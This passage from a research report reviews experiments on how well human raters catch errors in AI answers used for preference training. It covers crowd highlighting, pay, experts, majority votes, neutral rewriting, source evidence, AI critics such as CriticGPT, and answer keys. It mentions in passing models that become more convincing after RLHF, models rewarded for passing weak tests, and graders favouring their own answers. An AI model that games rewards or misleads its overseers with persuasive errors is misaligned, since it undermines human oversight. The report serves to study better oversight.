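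Asking crowd workers to highlight errors worked badly in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025). The study had 124 workers compare short AI-written blurbs about hotels with the full descriptions and highlight any errors. Each worker also got two attention checks, such as a blurb that listed views of the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. In a sample of 60 highlighted passages, 32 contained no error.

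The workers flagged plenty of claims as wrong, but many of the flags were false alarms. They seem to have flagged claims when they couldn't quickly find them in the description. Nobody judged the same blurbs without highlighting, so the study doesn't show whether highlighting made the workers better or worse at finding errors.

### Time and pay

Extra time helps only if raters use it to check something. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no correlation (0.10) between time spent and accuracy in a fact-checking experiment with no time limit. But people may have spent longer on claims they found hard, so this doesn't show how giving raters more time would affect their accuracy.

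There is also little evidence that bonuses help. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no difference, and Wen and colleagues' participants were worse at judging a model's answers after it had undergone RLHF, even though they earned more for correct judgements. Larger bonuses might help more. But if a developer pays only for errors found, raters have a reason to flag more answers, including sound ones, which lowers their criterion for reporting an error. The developer should also pay them for approving sound answers.

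### Experts and practice

In Wu and Aji's study, experts were much better than crowd raters at telling correct answers from badly wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence that some raters have higher sensitivity to errors. The raters were choosing between two answers, so a difference in criterion (how readily they call something an error) can't explain the gap.

The experts were better at finding errors, but they still favoured length. They rated long correct answers 140 Elo points above short correct ones for accuracy, compared with a gap of 93 points for the crowd. The larger gap doesn't mean length affected the experts more, because their ratings were more spread out in general.

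Trained experts with enough time can spot errors very accurately on suitable tasks. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students practised first, then spent about six minutes on each case. In a reliability test, annotators averaged 95.7 out of 100 on the F1 score, which is high only when both misses and false alarms are rare. The tasks were designed to have objective answers, and the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from expertise, training or time.

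Practice may help ordinary raters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Without assistance, workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round of experiments and 82.7% in the third, when the same pool had more experience. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers dropping out.

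Training adds to the cost. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), each worker received $40 for completing a training course and test, then $3.50 for every paragraph they annotated.

### Several raters per answer

Majority votes cancel out mistakes that raters don't share. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, combining an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters had made mistakes independently and every sentence had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was less than half as large, presumably because there were some sentences that most raters got wrong.

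Voting can also make the effect of style larger. Suppose each rater catches 60% of the errors in hedged answers and 40% in confident ones, flags 10% of sound answers in either tone, and makes mistakes independently of the others:

| Who flags the answer | Hedged errors caught | Confident errors caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| At least three of five | 68% | 32% | 1% |
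| At least one of five | 99% | 92% | 41% |

The majority vote raises sensitivity for both tones, because false alarms almost disappear. For confident answers, $d'$ rises from 1.0 to 1.9, even though the vote catches fewer errors than a single rater does. But the gap in detection rates between the tones grows from 20 percentage points to about 36, so a larger share of the missed errors are in confident answers. Rejecting every answer that at least one rater flags catches nearly all the errors, but it also discards 41% of the sound answers. Neither rule catches a confident falsehood that all five raters overlook.

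### Rewriting both answers in a neutral style

A developer could have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style, show raters only the rewrites, and record their choices as preferences between the original answers. A confident tone in the originals could then no longer discourage raters from checking for errors. No study appears to have tested this with human raters.

The closest test used AI graders, which tend to favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another model rewrote both competing answers in the same humorous style. Measured self-preference fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for one grader and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a smaller one. Some of the preference remained, possibly because the graders also favoured the content of their own answers.

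Neutral rewriting can also remove useful information. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used it to hide whether a person or an AI had written a peer review. Its instructions required a model to delete hedges, opinions and suggestions, and to reduce every sentence to 12–18 words. Such instructions would turn the guess "Hearst Castle may perhaps be the work of Giancarlo Fabbroni" into a firm claim, and the rater would lose a reason to look it up.

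In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 11% of the confident answers and 43% of the hedged ones were wrong. A rater with a $d'$ of 1.7 who uses the best criterion for each tone catches 59% of all the errors. If every answer has the same tone, the rater catches 51% using the best single criterion and raises about the same number of false alarms. The rater then catches more of the errors in originally confident answers (51% instead of 35%) but far fewer of those in originally hedged ones (51% instead of 75%).

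Neutral rewriting is therefore most attractive when a model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. The developer would also have to check the rewrites, since the rewriting model may correct a mistake or introduce one. GPT-4o, for example, fixed typos in Reber and colleagues' film reviews without being asked.

### Sources and explanations

Si and colleagues compared two ways of helping people check facts. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had based on Wikipedia and written to fool others. Eighty crowd workers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw the claims with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which were based on the same paragraphs.

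People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. But the two kinds of help had very different effects when ChatGPT was wrong, which happened on 22% of the claims:

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
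|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The paragraphs probably raised overall accuracy by improving sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Half the claims were true, so a change in criterion (how readily people call a claim true) could by itself have raised accuracy from 59% to 73% only if people without help had been extremely biased, for example by calling about nine in ten claims true.

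When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than chance. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. The most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. This clue may become rarer, since Wen and colleagues' model contradicted itself less after RLHF.

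Showing readers arguments for both sides prevented most of this harm but also removed much of the benefit, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the error and its argument against correctly ranked him fifth, but some readers believed the argument for it.

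If the rates in the table held elsewhere, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than paragraphs whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Even then, the remaining errors would be the ones an AI can defend convincingly, and training on the preference data could reward them.

The links in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment also raised sensitivity. But sources have to contain all the evidence needed to check a claim. In Si and colleagues' test, the ten paragraphs did so only 81.5% of the time, and people were much less accurate when they didn't.

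### AI critiques

OpenAI tried a more direct form of help with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors were asked to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other AI models then wrote critiques, and the contractors ranked them. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found a real problem or only sounded good.

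CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more of them than the reviewers did. Both models reported more nonexistent bugs than the reviewers.

People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT did by itself but more than people without help, so part of their gain over unaided reviewers could come from being more willing to call something a problem. They also added comments less often than they kept or deleted CriticGPT's, so a bug that CriticGPT missed had a good chance of staying missed.

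McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time.

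This comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. It still suggests that real preference data contained errors that raters had missed. The study did not train a model on the improved judgements, and it warned that critics could introduce biases of their own.

### Newer experiments with AI help

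Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's report are useful to raters. They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, on which it was right only about 60% of the time. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when shown search results and quotations from web pages, a significant improvement.

When raters saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed this advantage. Raters then scored 84–86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These figures don't separate accurate from inaccurate sentences, so part of the gain from evidence alone could come from a change in how readily raters call a sentence inaccurate.

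The benefit also depended on raters' experience. By the third round, unaided raters had improved, and the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. In that round, the full report with the AI's confidence score made people less accurate.

An AI's suggestions can be harmful even when average accuracy rises. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and plans for AI agents. One AI assistant offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. Another split the task into parts and filled in those it had high confidence in. The group's answer was the majority or most common answer among three people.

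Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on questions that the AI model got wrong when answering alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second, so people made about 40% fewer corrections with the assistants than without them. Showing alternatives didn't solve the problem. In one test of deception, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which one the AI preferred.

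Some of this looks like a change in criterion, with people who had an assistant being more willing to call a plan safe. They recognised 81.2% or 84.9% of detailed unsafe plans, depending on the assistant, compared with 89.7% for people without help, but they were more accurate on safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove that the assistants caused the differences.

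Both assistants worked without web search and gave people answers to accept or reject, which may be why they did worse than Jain and colleagues' quotations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also found that help with citations made people checking court files in debt cases 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster. A larger share of their positive findings were correct, and there was no evidence that they missed more, which together suggest higher sensitivity.

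People and an AI can also divide the work. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people assisted with evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the approach depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 such combinations, and on average even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone.

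A developer can test any such assistant by planting mistakes in its advice. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with AI scores for teaching videos, showing 12 experts 26 wrong scores mixed with 80 correct ones. The assisted experts' hit rate is the share of wrong scores they reject, and their false alarm rate is the share of correct scores they reject.

### Rewards that don't need a rater

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer regardless of its tone. A program that compares the architect's name with an answer key gives the wrong answer "Fabbroni" a zero, whether the response says "perhaps" or "without doubt". Developers can also run code against tests or compare the result of a calculation with a known solution.

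Tests and answer keys catch only the errors they were designed to check for. Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which favoured programs that worked only on simple cases. An answer key also leaves the rest of the text unchecked, so a model could name a building's architect correctly and invent the date.

Many questions have no answer key, so developers sometimes have an AI grader apply a rubric, a list of criteria, to each answer. Style can still influence the grader's judgements. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), rubric-based judgements generally became less accurate when the worse answer was longer or formatted, especially in ordinary chat and on safety questions. Comparing an answer with alternatives while writing the rubric reduced the problem by discouraging criteria about style.

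| Remedy | Evidence on sensitivity | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for errors before scoring | Makes errors count more, with no sign of better detection | Twice the pay per pair in one study | Raters still miss what they can't see |
| Highlighting errors | Better agreement in translation, many false alarms for hotel blurbs | About £800 for 496 blurbs, including pilots | Raters may mark whatever they can't find |
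| More time or pay | Little sign of improvement | Longer hours or bonuses | Neither supplies missing knowledge |
| Experts and training | Clearly higher for experts choosing between answers | Scarce raters, paid training | Experts still favour length |
| Several raters | Rises if their mistakes differ | Several judgements per answer | Shared mistakes survive |
| Neutral rewriting | Untested on people | Rewriting and checking every answer | Useful hedges disappear |
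| Sources | Rises in several fact-checking experiments | More reading time | Evidence may be missing |
| AI critiques and verdicts | More errors caught, but also more false alarms or copied mistakes | Building and testing the assistant | Raters trust convincing mistakes |
| Tests and answer keys | No rater needed | Writing good checks | Many answers can't be checked this way |
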